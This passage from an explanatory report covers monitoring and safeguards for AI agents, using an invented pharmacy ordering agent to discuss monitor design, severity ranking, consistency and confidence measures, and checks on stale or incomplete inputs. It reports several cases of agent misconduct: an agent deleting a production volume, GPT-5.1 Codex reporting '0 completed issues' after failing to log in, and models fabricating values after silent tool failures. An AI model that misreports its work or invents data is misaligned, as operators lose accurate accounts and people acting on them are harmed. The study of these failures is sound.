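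The location of the check also matters, because a gate that covers only Cursor's standard tools might miss a deletion sent straight to Railway. Railway can check every deletion that reaches its API. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out authenticated requests without further confirmation, so requiring it could disrupt them. Railway instead extended its dashboard's existing 48-hour undo period to the API. A script can still delete a volume without a person present, but the customer can reverse a mistake within that period.

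This would have helped PocketOS, whose customers noticed the failure at once. It would have helped less if the agent had deleted an archive that nobody opened for a month.

### What an average can hide

Checks after a run can cover thousands of actions, and overseers usually summarise them with an average. Suppose the pharmacy's agent places 1,000 orders a month. Of these, 950 are routine and 50 are complex, because the medicine comes in several strengths and pack sizes. Pharmacists check them all and count the correct ones:

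| Month | Routine orders correct | Complex orders correct | All orders correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 912 of 950 (96.0%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 957 of 1,000 (95.7%) |
| August | 917 of 950 (96.5%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 957 of 1,000 (95.7%) |
| September | 922 of 950 (97.1%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 957 of 1,000 (95.7%) |

The average stays at 95.7% while the number of wrong complex orders triples, from 5 to 15. The overall variance stays the same too, because for outcomes that are either right or wrong it is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share that are right. The pharmacist has to separate the complex orders from the routine ones to see the change. Even then, the fall from 45 to 40 in one month could easily be chance, but the fall to 35 is stronger evidence.

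Variance is more informative when the monitor measures a quantity. An agent that orders 50 packs too many one night and 50 too few the next has an average error of zero, but the spread of its errors shows that it is unreliable.

Boston and colleagues make this objection to averages and propose also tracking the variance within each category. They assess an agent on quality (whether the result is correct), suitability (whether the agent followed its instructions and the required process), and efficiency (whether the result justified the time, computing and human review it took). An agent that orders the right amount of morphine without the required signature does well on quality but badly on suitability.

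The monitors also differ in scope. A within-run monitor compares items in the same run, and a cross-run monitor compares one run with others. A structural monitor checks that the parts of the system are connected properly, for instance that the agent processed every document it received.

To decide which findings people should see, Boston and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a system can fail and rank them by risk. Their four severity levels come from a US military safety standard. The examples in the last column apply them to the pharmacy:

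| Level | Meaning | Response | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The failure compromises the whole process | Stop automated work and alert a person | The agent uses stolen credentials to order |
| L2, critical | The result is materially wrong or misses something significant | A person reviews it before anybody relies on it | The agent orders 3,600 packs instead of 360 |
| L3, marginal | The result is degraded but usable | People review a sample from time to time | The agent orders 370 packs instead of 360 |
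| L4, negligible | The failure has little effect | Software handles or defers it | The agent reads the price list twice |

The full method also considers how likely a failure is and how widely its effects spread, but the published test used severity alone.

That test used ten accounting documents for each of 120 fictional companies. For 100 companies, the researchers ran the agent once on clean documents and once on a version with a single planted error, such as a wrong total or an impossible sequence of dates. The other 20 companies had only a clean run, for a total of 220 runs. The agent had two known defects. It treated every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. The agent reported no errors in any run. The monitors, all rule-based or statistical, examined the records afterwards.

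The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The severity ranking sent 243 of them to people, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of those arose only because the simulator had counted hidden system files as documents. The other 23 were about runs in which the agent had extracted unusually little information.

The reduction is weak evidence that the ranking works. Each monitor had a suggested severity before the test, and the counts match those suggestions exactly, so the size of the reduction follows from how the researchers labelled the monitors. The invoice defect produced 10,057 findings, all ranked L3 ("degraded but usable"), and the test routed them to automated tracking without human review. That description hardly fits an agent that misreads most of its documents and finds no errors. Anyone who saw the total would have noticed a problem, but the ranking assessed each finding separately.

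The monitors' findings did not differ between the runs with planted errors and the clean ones, though Boston and colleagues had expected variance to separate the two. They suggest that the agent's defects hid the errors, which is plausible because the agent handled every document in the same wrong way. Variance did separate constant faults from intermittent ones. The number of findings from the invoice defect hardly changed from run to run, while the cross-run monitors found nothing in most runs and one or two problems in others.

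The researchers conclude that companies should start monitoring early, because the first findings will be defects in how the system is put together. They predict that monitors will detect individual errors once engineers have repaired those defects, but they have not tested this. The pharmacy can apply this advice with little effort. It should first check that the agent processes all 1,912 records in the stock table, and then look for wrong quantities.

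### Consistency and confidence

An overseer can also learn something by giving the agent the same task several times. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored how consistent the outcomes were. If the agent succeeded in a share $p$ of the runs, the task's score is

$$c = (2p - 1)^2$$

and outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. Five successes out of five give a task a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the agent is consistently wrong.

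Two further measures compare the agent's actions across runs, one by how often the agent uses each type of action and the other by the order of the actions. If the agent makes the same four calls in two runs but swaps the stock and price queries, the first measure gives a perfect 1 and the second gives 0.5. Another measure tracks how much the cost, time and number of calls vary.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest were not reliably better. The models varied less in the types of action they chose than in the order of those actions. This variation appeared even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

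The pharmacy can't calculate outcome consistency until it knows whether the order was right, but at two in the morning it can run the decision five times with ordering disabled and compare the quantities. If four runs give 360 and one gives 3,600, the recorder should hold the order. Repeating the decision takes about five times as much computing. Differences in the sequence of queries are usually harmless, so the monitor should give them less weight.

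Predictability is how well an agent's confidence indicates whether it succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. They measured calibration, which is high if, for example, tasks with 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time, and discrimination, the probability that a successful task received a higher rating than a failed one. An agent that reports 95% confidence in every order and gets 95% right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the pharmacist choose which orders to check. A third measure, the Brier score, is based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome and reflects both properties.

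Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved in customer service but not in a set of open-ended research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even in customer service, most models' ratings were close to useless for choosing which results to accept, and only those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modestly useful. The customer service results cover 26 tasks, so small differences between models may not mean much. The pharmacy could reasonably hold an order because the agent reports low confidence, but it shouldn't let high confidence replace another check.

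### When the monitor fails with the agent

Rabanser and colleagues warn that a monitor built on a model shares the limitations of the agent it supervises. Adding another model to supervise the monitor raises the same problem. Rules can give guarantees about the conditions they test, but they cover few new kinds of failure. The researchers therefore want monitors that fail independently of the agent. They present this as an open problem and did not measure how often a monitor and an agent fail together.

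This can happen when both models have the same weakness. If the stock table has a column called "available", the agent and the monitor may both take it to mean packs on the shelf when it means packs not yet promised to a ward. Using a different company's model may help, but only partly, because models often share training data and make related mistakes, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

Both models can also lack the same evidence. In the stale-price pilot described earlier, the model judge distinguished misled runs from clean ones no better than chance. A more capable judge might not have done better if the transcripts contained no sign that the price was old. In that case, the monitor needs another source of information, and replacing the model would help little.

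The agent's explanations can also mislead the monitor. If the agent writes that it has confirmed the quantity with the ward, a model may accept this even though the trace contains no such call. The monitor should rely on the recorder's copy of the requests and responses. The pharmacy should also keep the recomputation rule, because arithmetic on the right column doesn't depend on how a model interprets the trace.

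### A normal order from a wrong stock count

None of these monitors is likely to catch the error caused by the stale stock table, which lists 140 packs when the shelf holds 540. The agent orders 360 packs, and the recomputation rule passes the order because 500 minus 140 is 360. The z-score is zero because 360 is the average of the last nine orders. Five trial runs will probably agree, because they all read the same table. A model that reads the trace will find that the quantity follows from the stock figure and that the agent had permission to order.

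If the table is still wrong the next night, the agent may order another 360 packs. A rule against reordering a medicine while an earlier order is open would catch the second order, but the first surplus would already be on its way. To flag the first order, a monitor needs information that isn't in the agent's actions, such as the delivery note or the time somebody last updated the stock figure.

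## Checking that inputs are up to date

To catch the mistaken order for 360 packs, the pharmacy has to find out whether the stock figure of 140 still matched the stock on the shelf when the agent read it. The log shows when somebody wrote the figure and when the agent read it, but the pharmacy needs to know two other times to judge whether the figure was up to date.

### Four times

Here are the four times for the figure of 140 packs, with invented details added to the example:

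| Time | For the figure of 140 packs |
|---|---|
| When it was true | From 3 October, 17:30, until 400 packs arrived on 5 October at 14:00 |
| When somebody recorded it | 3 October, 18:00 |
| When somebody last confirmed it | 4 October, 09:00, in a count of the shelf |
| When the agent read it | 6 October, 02:10 |

The figure had been false for about twelve hours when the agent read it. The pharmacy usually can't see when a figure stopped being true, because anybody who knew would have corrected it. It has to estimate the time, and the best starting point is the last time somebody confirmed the figure was right. File dates are a poor substitute, because if a program copies the stock table to a new file every night, the file will always look fresh, even if nobody has updated the counts for a week.

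The time of reading is the least informative of the four. Suppose the agent looks up the reorder level for amoxicillin on the hospital's intranet and finds a figure that the hospital replaced in 2023. The time of reading would be recent even though the figure is three years out of date. The outdated wiki page in the Amazon incident was a similar case.

Inputs are more likely to be out of date when an agent reads them from an intermediate copy. *Information Freshness in Cache Updating Systems* (2020) models a user who reads files from a cache, a temporary store that copies them from the source. When the source changes, the cache has to pick up the new version, and then the user has to fetch it. If the source changes again before the user fetches that version, the wait starts over.

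A trustworthy source doesn't guarantee that an input is up to date. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an authentic, unaltered record can stop applying when circumstances change.

### How old is too old

The pharmacy can convert the time since the last confirmation into a probability. Suppose the supplier changes the price of amoxicillin at random times, once every ten days on average, so that the rate $r$ is 0.1 changes per day. Divide the price's age $a$ into $n$ short intervals. The chance of a change in each interval is about $ra/n$, so the chance of no change in any of them is about $(1 - ra/n)^n$. This approaches $e^{-ra}$ as the intervals get shorter. The chance that the price has changed at least once is therefore

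$$P = 1 - e^{-ra}$$

For a price that somebody confirmed three days ago, this gives $1 - e^{-0.3}$, or about 26%. To set a maximum age, the pharmacy picks the highest probability $p$ it will accept and solves for $a$:

$$a_{\max} = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{r}$$

A 10% tolerance gives a maximum age of 0.105 ÷ 0.1 = 1.05 days, or about 25 hours. The price list in the log passes because it was 17 hours old when the agent read it, which gives a 7% chance that it had changed.

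Search engines have the same problem with their stored copies of web pages. *Modeling Updates of Scholarly Webpages Using Archived Data* (2020) derives the same formula for these copies, and *Online Learning for Active Cache Synchronization* (2020) describes random change as the usual assumption in web crawling research.

The pharmacy also has to estimate $r$, and simple counting underestimates it. Suppose a pharmacist checks the price every ten days and finds a new one 60% of the time. Dividing 0.6 by ten gives 0.06 changes a day, which is too low because some of those intervals contained two or more changes. Setting $1 - e^{-10r}$ equal to 0.6 gives 0.092 a day, or about one change every eleven days instead of every seventeen. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (Avrachenkov, Patil and Thoppe, 2020) gives three methods that update the estimate after each visit with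 very little computation and need to know only whether the page has changed since the last visit.

The rate should include only changes that would affect the decision. The amoxicillin count may change ten times a day as wards take a pack or two, and counting them all would give a maximum age of 15 minutes. If only deliveries and large withdrawals are counted, and they come once every four days, the maximum age is about ten hours. The figure of 140 is too old by that limit, since it was last confirmed 41 hours earlier.

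Small tolerances also add up. If an order depends on three inputs that change independently, and each has a 10% chance of being out of date, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them is.

The formula is unreliable when changes aren't random. If the supplier publishes new prices every Monday at 09:00, a price retrieved on Sunday evening is out of date by Monday noon, while one retrieved at Monday noon is still current on Saturday. Changes can also come in clusters, for instance when a shortage raises the price of forty medicines in one afternoon. *Modeling Updates of Scholarly Webpages Using Archived Data* notes that some updates are correlated and that the rate can drift over time. The agent's own actions also cause changes. Once it has ordered 360 packs, any earlier record of how many packs are on order is wrong, however recent it is.

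Direct evidence of a change is better than an average rate of change. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) combines the two. To find the chance that a copy is still fresh, it starts with the chance that no unannounced change has occurred, then multiplies by the chance of a false positive for each signal received. Suppose the supplier sends emails about price changes, one in five of these emails does not affect amoxicillin, and unannounced changes happen every twenty days on average. A day-old price has a 95% chance of being current if no email has arrived. After one email, the chance is 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. A delivery note for 400 packs is stronger evidence than an email, because it proves that any earlier stock figure is out of date.

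### Expiry times and re-reading

An expiry time is the simplest way to apply a maximum age. The pharmacy stores it with each record, and the recorder holds any order that depends on an expired record until a person or program has confirmed the record again. The main drawback is wasted checks, since with a 10% tolerance, nine out of ten will find no change. This hardly matters for a price list that arrives as one file, but it matters for a shelf count, which takes a person several minutes. A change just after a check can also go unnoticed until the next one.

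If the pharmacy can't check everything this often, it can prioritize the checks that matter most. *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) weights each page by importance and looks for the checking rates that keep the whole collection freshest within a fixed limit on total checking. The pharmacy could give more weight to medicines that are expensive or that patients can't go without.

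Another safeguard is to reread the data just before an action that can't be undone. This takes one more query and a short delay. It catches changes recorded in the source since the agent first looked, such as a stock update at 02:11. It doesn't help if the source itself is out of date. The recorder could then reread the stock table a second before the order and still get 140.

Even a correct second reading can go out of date while the agent is thinking. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer screen, calls an action stale if it was valid when the agent chose it but the screen changed before the agent carried it out. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tested remedies on an agent that had to click on a moving balloon. Having the agent look and decide again worked 99% of the time when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still. It failed when the balloon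 kept moving, because the second decision also took time. Letting software adjust the pending click took about a thousandth of a second, but this can't correct a decision that is no longer right.

In the pharmacy, the recorder could do the same with arithmetic. If the second reading shows 180 packs, it can reduce the order from 360 to 320 without consulting the model. If it shows 540, the order is unnecessary and the recorder should drop it. For prices, the supplier can close the remaining gap by rejecting any order whose stated price is out of date.

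Verifying everything an agent knows before each action would be slow, so Peng and colleagues' system, StateWise, checks only the records that affect the planned action. To find them, it removes or alters one record at a time and has the agent plan again to see whether the action changes. It verifies those records by looking at the current environment or asking the developer, then corrects any errors in the stored records so that they don't return in the next task.

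Peng and colleagues tested StateWise on 150 coding tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent. Corrupting a single stored record cut the share of correct and safe outcomes from 80.7% to 38.7%, and 42.7% of runs then included an unsafe action. With StateWise, the share rose to 93.3% and no run included an unsafe action. Because this is higher than the 80.7% the agent achieved with correct records, part of the gain must come from StateWise's other checks rather than fresher data. The repeated planning also requires extra model calls.

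Few tests would reveal the problem StateWise addresses. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that benchmarks count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, even if the information it was based on later turns out to be out of date.

### Old versions and second sources

When a new value arrives, the pharmacy can overwrite the old one or keep it and mark it as replaced. Overwriting saves space and prevents the agent from confusing the two values, but it destroys the history that an investigator would need, and a mistaken overwrite can't be undone. *LatticeMind* (2026) describes a memory that keeps both versions and marks the replaced one as superseded, or as contested if the conflict is unresolved.

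Marking data as outdated helps only if the software that retrieves the data uses those markers. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested Graphiti, a memory system for agents, on 150 facts that had changed. Graphiti correctly invalidated 157 of 179 outdated entries, but its default search didn't use this information and ranked a current fact first only 34.7% of the time. When Murshed made the search prefer valid entries, the figure rose to 83.3%.

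Someone also has to decide which version is right. The usual rule is to use the newest, but *MemTxn* (2026) stresses that such a rule only selects by time and doesn't establish what is true. If the stock database resends last week's file by mistake, the most recently received figure is the wrong one.

The pharmacy can check the table against a second source by adding deliveries to the last shelf count and subtracting what the wards have taken. For amoxicillin this gives 140 + 400 = 540, which contradicts the table. The comparison requires another data feed and someone to resolve disagreements. It works only if the sources are independent, because two reports generated from the same stock table will agree even when both are wrong.

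When two values disagree, the software should keep both visible until somebody resolves the conflict. *MoM* (2026) tested this with 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object and a later check resolved the conflict. A memory that recorded the conflict and then its resolution led to the right answer 97.9% of the time. A memory that only stored all the reports did so 57.1% of the time, although it usually detected the conflict.

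### Whether a model can judge age

All these safeguards need extra software, and it would be simpler to show the agent the dates and let it decide what to check again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, ranging from published regulations to stock markets. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up, and the user asks a follow-up question after a short, medium or long gap. At least five people judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

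The researchers scored 18 models by averaging two rates: how often a model looked again when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they didn't. Guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With timestamps on every message, none exceeded 65%. The timestamps made most models look things up more often, whether or not people wanted them to. The researchers also examined the Qwen3 models' written reasoning, which mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

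Reminding models that time had passed made almost no difference. Detailed rules with examples helped a few advanced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, and training on part of the dataset produced large gains in small open models. However, TicToc measures agreement with human preferences, not whether the data had changed. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

There is some evidence that the problem persists in newer models. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changed the commands available to agents during a task and counted how often they still used the old ones. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 2.33 times per task, about as often as the older Sonnet 4.5, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 0.93 times.

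### Recognising an old fact and acting on the new one

An agent may know that a fact is out of date and still act on it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested for this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one without saying so. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

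- whether the old fact still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?")
- a question that assumes it does ("since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan?")
- a request that depends on the new fact without mentioning it ("can you suggest a commute plan?")

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When both remarks were about the same thing, such as where the user lives, it recognised the old fact as outdated 92% of the time. It used the new fact in a plan 71% of the time and rejected the false assumption only 30% of the time. When the change was indirect, as with the broken leg, the three figures fell to 69%, 55% and 14%.

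The low scores on false assumptions are worrying for the pharmacy, because instructions often contain assumptions. If a pharmacist writes "we're down to 140 packs, so please reorder", the agent may accept the number even though it has seen the delivery note. The scenarios in STALE are harder in one respect, because nobody states the change outright.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) evaluated agents' actions instead of their answers, over 23,440 scored sessions in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, the agent learned a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, received a revised value in another and had to use the latest value in a third. Agents with a memory that retrieves similar passages often received the old and new values together. In 55 sessions, the retrieved passages included the right value, but the agent acted on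 it in only 30. That result comes from one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the automatic scoring missed some cases where the agent had used the value in a different format.

Across three models and three kinds of work, this sort of retrieval succeeded between 30% and 95% of the time. Memories that overwrote old values, or rewrote a summary after each session, succeeded between 70% and 100% of the time. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5, retrieval scored 75% and both alternatives scored 100%. But overwriting depends on extracting the right facts. When Mishra and Mishra replaced hand-written extraction patterns with a language model, success on one set of IT tasks fell by 60 percentage points.

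An agent's failure to act isn't always a fault. In one of their results, Claude Opus 4.8 quoted the revised refund correctly but declined to pay it, because the only evidence for the new amount was the user's word. The benchmark scored this as a failure, but a shop might well prefer the refusal.

An outdated value in a model's input can cause errors even when the current value is also there. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the statements included the newest fact and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 new errors repeated the obsolete value. The newest facts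 were invented and often contradicted common knowledge (in one, Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the models may have chosen the obsolete values because they matched what the models had learned in training.

Murshed's StaleBench uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for, and reports results on 468 of them. A search by similarity put an outdated version first 53% of the time, because the old and new statements match the question equally well. Sorting the top results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly only 32.9% of the time when given the sorted results, down from 55.8% with the unsorted ones.

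To find out why, Murshed compared two memories that returned the same current statement first for every question. One also returned old versions below it, and the other had removed them. Qwen2.5-14B scored 32.7% with the old versions and 98.3% without them, and GLM-4.6 scored 68.4% and 97.9%. A test of only the top result would have rated the two memories as equal.

Showing the year beside each statement nearly closed the gap, and Qwen2.5-14B then scored 98.3% with either memory. Timestamps helped little in TicToc, but its task is different. In StaleBench the model sees both versions and only has to pick the later date, while in TicToc it sees one old reading and has to judge whether things have probably changed since. The pharmacy's agent is in the same position as the model in TicToc, because nothing it reads on 6 October contains the figure 540.

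### Tracking freshness in code

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, compared the two approaches directly. An agent had to answer a question from a set of files. As soon as it had read a file with an altered fact, the researchers restored the original, so the agent was left holding an outdated copy. They then tried four ways of handling the change, with 40 questions for each model:

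| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 correct | 15 correct | 24 correct |
| Alert that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must view the exact change before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Code corrects or removes the outdated text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to read the file again. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. The code, a system called Concord, relied less on the model. It recorded which file each passage came from and checked for edits. If an edit was small, it corrected the passage in place. If the edit was larger, it removed the passage and told the agent to read the file again. Concord used 46% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) than the method that made the agent view the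 change, and also fewer than giving the agent no help.

The method got a perfect score on 40 questions, but every edit in the test went through a tool that Concord was monitoring, so Concord never missed one. If a supplier changed a price on its own system, Concord would get no such signal, and the pharmacy would have to rely on expiry times and repeated queries.

Code is the better choice for the pharmacy's three tables, because subtracting two dates and comparing the result with a limit needs no judgement, takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every night. A model is more useful for changes that no rule covers. For example, an email might report that a ward is closing, which would make last month's demand a poor guide. The model can check for outdated data when the email arrives instead of when the agent is about to order. Chao and colleagues built a prototype in which a model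 decides, as each new fact comes in, which older ones to retire. It raised the overall score of GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising outdated facts and rejecting false assumptions, but the agent still used the new fact in its plans less than half the time.

Conclusions that the agent has already drawn are harder to track. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Concord doesn't revise summaries or plans that were based on outdated text. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), small models received notes containing superseded conclusions, and in one condition at least 94% of their wrong actions repeated the outdated value. If the pharmacy's agent has written itself a note that amoxicillin is running out, correcting the stock table won't remove the note. The pharmacy can clear such notes before each run, or store each note with the records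 it came from, so that code can delete the note when any of those records changes.

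## Checking that inputs are complete and intact

A stock table that somebody updated a minute ago can still lack a whole ward, or list 14 packs where the shelf holds 140. Figures that are intact but out of date need the freshness checks described earlier. The faults below need different ones:

| Fault | In the pharmacy | Why it is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records | The stock table arrives without ward 7 | The other wards look normal |
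| Missing field | The drug register arrives without its signature column | A blank can look like "no signature needed" |
| Truncated response | The price list stops after 1,000 of 1,640 products | The first 1,000 prices are right |
| Empty response | A search for open orders returns nothing | There may be no open orders |
| Altered value | The figure for amoxicillin changes from 140 to 14 | 14 is a plausible number of packs |

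*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* reports 91 confirmed silent failures from an audit of 15 scientific databases and similar resources that agents reach through a collection called ToolUniverse. The most common issue was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by problems with searching, filtering and ranking (20). Most of the failures arose in the databases' own interfaces for software (52) or in the wrappers, the small programs that connect those interfaces to the agent (25).

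The audit can't show how common these faults are. The researchers used a language model to search each tool's documentation and problem reports for likely faults, then wrote tests aimed at those faults. They checked 198 test cases by hand and warn that the proportions are not representative. A hospital's stock database might have fewer faults than these tools, or different ones.

### What an empty response means

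Before ordering, the pharmacy's agent checks the supplier's system for open amoxicillin orders and receives an empty list. If there are no open orders, the agent should order 360 packs. But if the list is empty because the agent's login has expired, 360 packs may already be on their way, and the agent could buy them twice.

*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a benchmark of software engineering tasks, describes a similar mistake. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had to list the completed issues in a project-tracking system but couldn't log in correctly. After many attempts, it wrote a script that reported "0 completed issues".

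Empty output can mislead people too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant agent that Wu operates. In one, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system was blocking access. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output, and the investigation recorded this as normal. Wu has since changed the tools to report explicitly when they are refused access.

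An empty response can also mean that the agent's query was wrong. In *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, an agent searched a register of clinical trials for "FDAAA 801 violations" and found nothing, because the register's search term was just "FDAAA 801".

A source can make the difference between "none exist" and "the query failed" clear by reporting a status separately from the data:

| What happened | Status | Data |
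|---|---|---|
| There are no open orders | Complete, 0 records | Empty list |
| The system refused the login | Error: access denied | None |
| The query took too long | Error: timeout | None |
| One of two order databases was offline | Partial: archive missing | The orders found so far |

The pharmacy can then hold any order that depends on a response whose status isn't "complete". If the supplier's system doesn't report a status, the pharmacy can send a control query for a record it knows exists, such as last month's amoxicillin order. If that also comes back empty, the connection or login has probably failed. If the old order appears, the original empty list is more likely to be correct, although the agent may still have used the wrong search term.

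This is harder with search engines. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot detect its own failures, so any refusal to answer must be based on a prediction.

Marking a failed tool call as an error makes a large difference to how honestly an agent answers. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool's response didn't support, or invented a reason for withholding one. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool's response had the status "error". When the status was "ok", the rate of dishonest answers was 3.5% for truncated responses, 8.1% for empty ones, 14.0% for a missing field, 23.3% for corrupted values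 and 45.3% when the word "REDACTED" replaced the value.

Across all the faults, the rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87% when the researchers told the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". The pharmacy's software could read that line and hold the order if the retrieval had failed. But the test contained no good responses, so it doesn't show how often the model would write "FAILED" when the data was sound. Most of the results come from this one model, and a larger model from the same family graded the answers.

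Sethi and colleagues suggest that software between the tool and the agent could turn silent failures into explicit errors, but they have not tested this. The pharmacy's recorder could do this by replacing "ok" with "error" whenever a response fails one of the checks below.

### Schemas and required fields

A schema lists the fields a response should contain and the type of each. For the price list, it might require a product code, a whole number for the pack size and a number for the price. A check against this schema catches a price of "N/A" but accepts a pack size of 14 in place of 140, because both are whole numbers.

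Many schemas treat some fields as optional, so the pharmacy should also list the fields the agent needs, such as the signature column, and reject blanks in them.

Programs should find fields by name, not position. One program in Wu's system read a language model's output by counting lines. When the model left out a line, every later field moved up by one, and users received messages with a separator in place of the title. Similarly, if the supplier removed a column from the price list, a program that takes the price from the fourth column might read the pack size instead and record a price of £21. A check of types alone would accept this because it is a valid number.

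A schema also can't detect that a field is missing if the schema's author never knew about it. In *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, the wrapper for a microbial genome database dropped the measures of each genome's quality, so the agent couldn't tell a good genome from a contaminated one. A schema based on the wrapper's output would have accepted every response. To find such a gap, somebody has to compare the wrapper's output with the original source.

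### Counts, pages and truncation

Suppose 1,200 of the stock table's 1,912 records list the medicines held on twelve wards, with 100 records for each ward. One night, the records for ward 7 don't arrive. The number of ward records falls by

$$\frac{1200 - 1100}{1200} = \frac{1}{12} \approx 8.3\%$$

The pharmacy lets this total vary by 10% because wards add and drop medicines, so the table passes. The agent sees no shortage on ward 7 and orders nothing for it. A count by ward would reveal the gap, because ward 7 has 0 records instead of the expected 100.

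With $n$ equal groups, losing one lowers the total by $1/n$. A 10% tolerance therefore misses the loss of a whole group whenever there are more than ten. A 5% tolerance would catch the loss of ward 7, but it would cause false alarms if the total often varied by more than that. It would also miss the loss of a small ward with 40 of the 1,200 records. Counting by ward also catches errors that cancel out in the total. If ward 7's records are missing and ward 8's arrive twice, the total is still 1,200, but the two ward counts are 0 and 200.

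Long results often arrive in pages. If the drug register sends its 2,075 records in pages of 1,000, an agent that stops after two pages misses the last 75 records, which in an alphabetical list could include the blood thinner warfarin. When the source states a total, software can compare it with the number of different product codes received. Repeated codes should count only once, because a record added during the download can push another onto the next page, causing the agent to receive that record twice. When the source states no total, the software should keep requesting pages until one comes back empty, and treat a round number of records as a warning.

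Some sources also cap their results. According to *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, EMDB, a database of structures from electron microscopy, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000. An agent using the European Union's register of clinical trials misjudged whether its results were complete because they were split across pages.

Agents may ignore even an explicit warning that a response is incomplete. Kottamasu and colleagues gave 11 models 100 tasks in which they had to diagnose a software failure from logs and other records. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 received 15,729 characters of logs and narrowed its query until it had isolated the error in 264 characters. DeepSeek V3.2 received 16,515 characters and a truncation warning, but it ignored the warning and changed files based on incomplete data.

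In failed runs on these 100 tasks, ignored truncation warnings made up 15% of the failure signals that reviewers found. Because this figure is a share of problems in failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents ignore the truncation warnings they receive. Software engineers wrote the logs for the test, placing 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among 500 to 1,000 normal lines. The newest models tested date from early 2026.

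*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites research by Petrova and colleagues in which agents rarely requested the rest of an over-long response. The pharmacy shouldn't leave this to the agent. Its own software can fetch the remaining pages, or hold the order if it can't get them.

### Comparing with a second system

A control total can reveal a changed figure, which counting records can't. The stock database sends the total number of packs along with the table, and the recorder adds up the column itself. If the amoxicillin figure changed from 140 to 14 on the way, the recorder's sum will be 126 packs too low. Two errors can cancel out in the total, so a hash of the whole table is a stricter test. Neither check will catch a figure that somebody mistyped into the database, because the database calculates both from the wrong number.

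To find that kind of error, the pharmacy has to reconcile the table with another system by matching their records one by one. For example, every product in the stock table should also be in the drug register. If one isn't, either the register is incomplete or the hospital has a medicine it isn't supposed to buy. The pharmacy can also match its orders with the supplier's invoices. It needs to allow for delays, or it will get a false alarm whenever an invoice arrives a day after the order.

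A separate count would have helped in another of Kottamasu and colleagues' tasks, which resembles the pharmacy's. GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a script to email an alert about products low in stock. The script reported three products when there were six, and the model never checked the script's output against the actual stock.

### Contracts learned from normal responses

Writing rules for every field of every tool takes a lot of work, so some researchers have software learn them from normal responses. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, call these rules outcome contracts. Each one describes an expected property of a tool's result or a relationship between the result and the request. The software accepts a rule only if it held in every example and there were enough examples:

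| Rule | Evidence needed | A violation in the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
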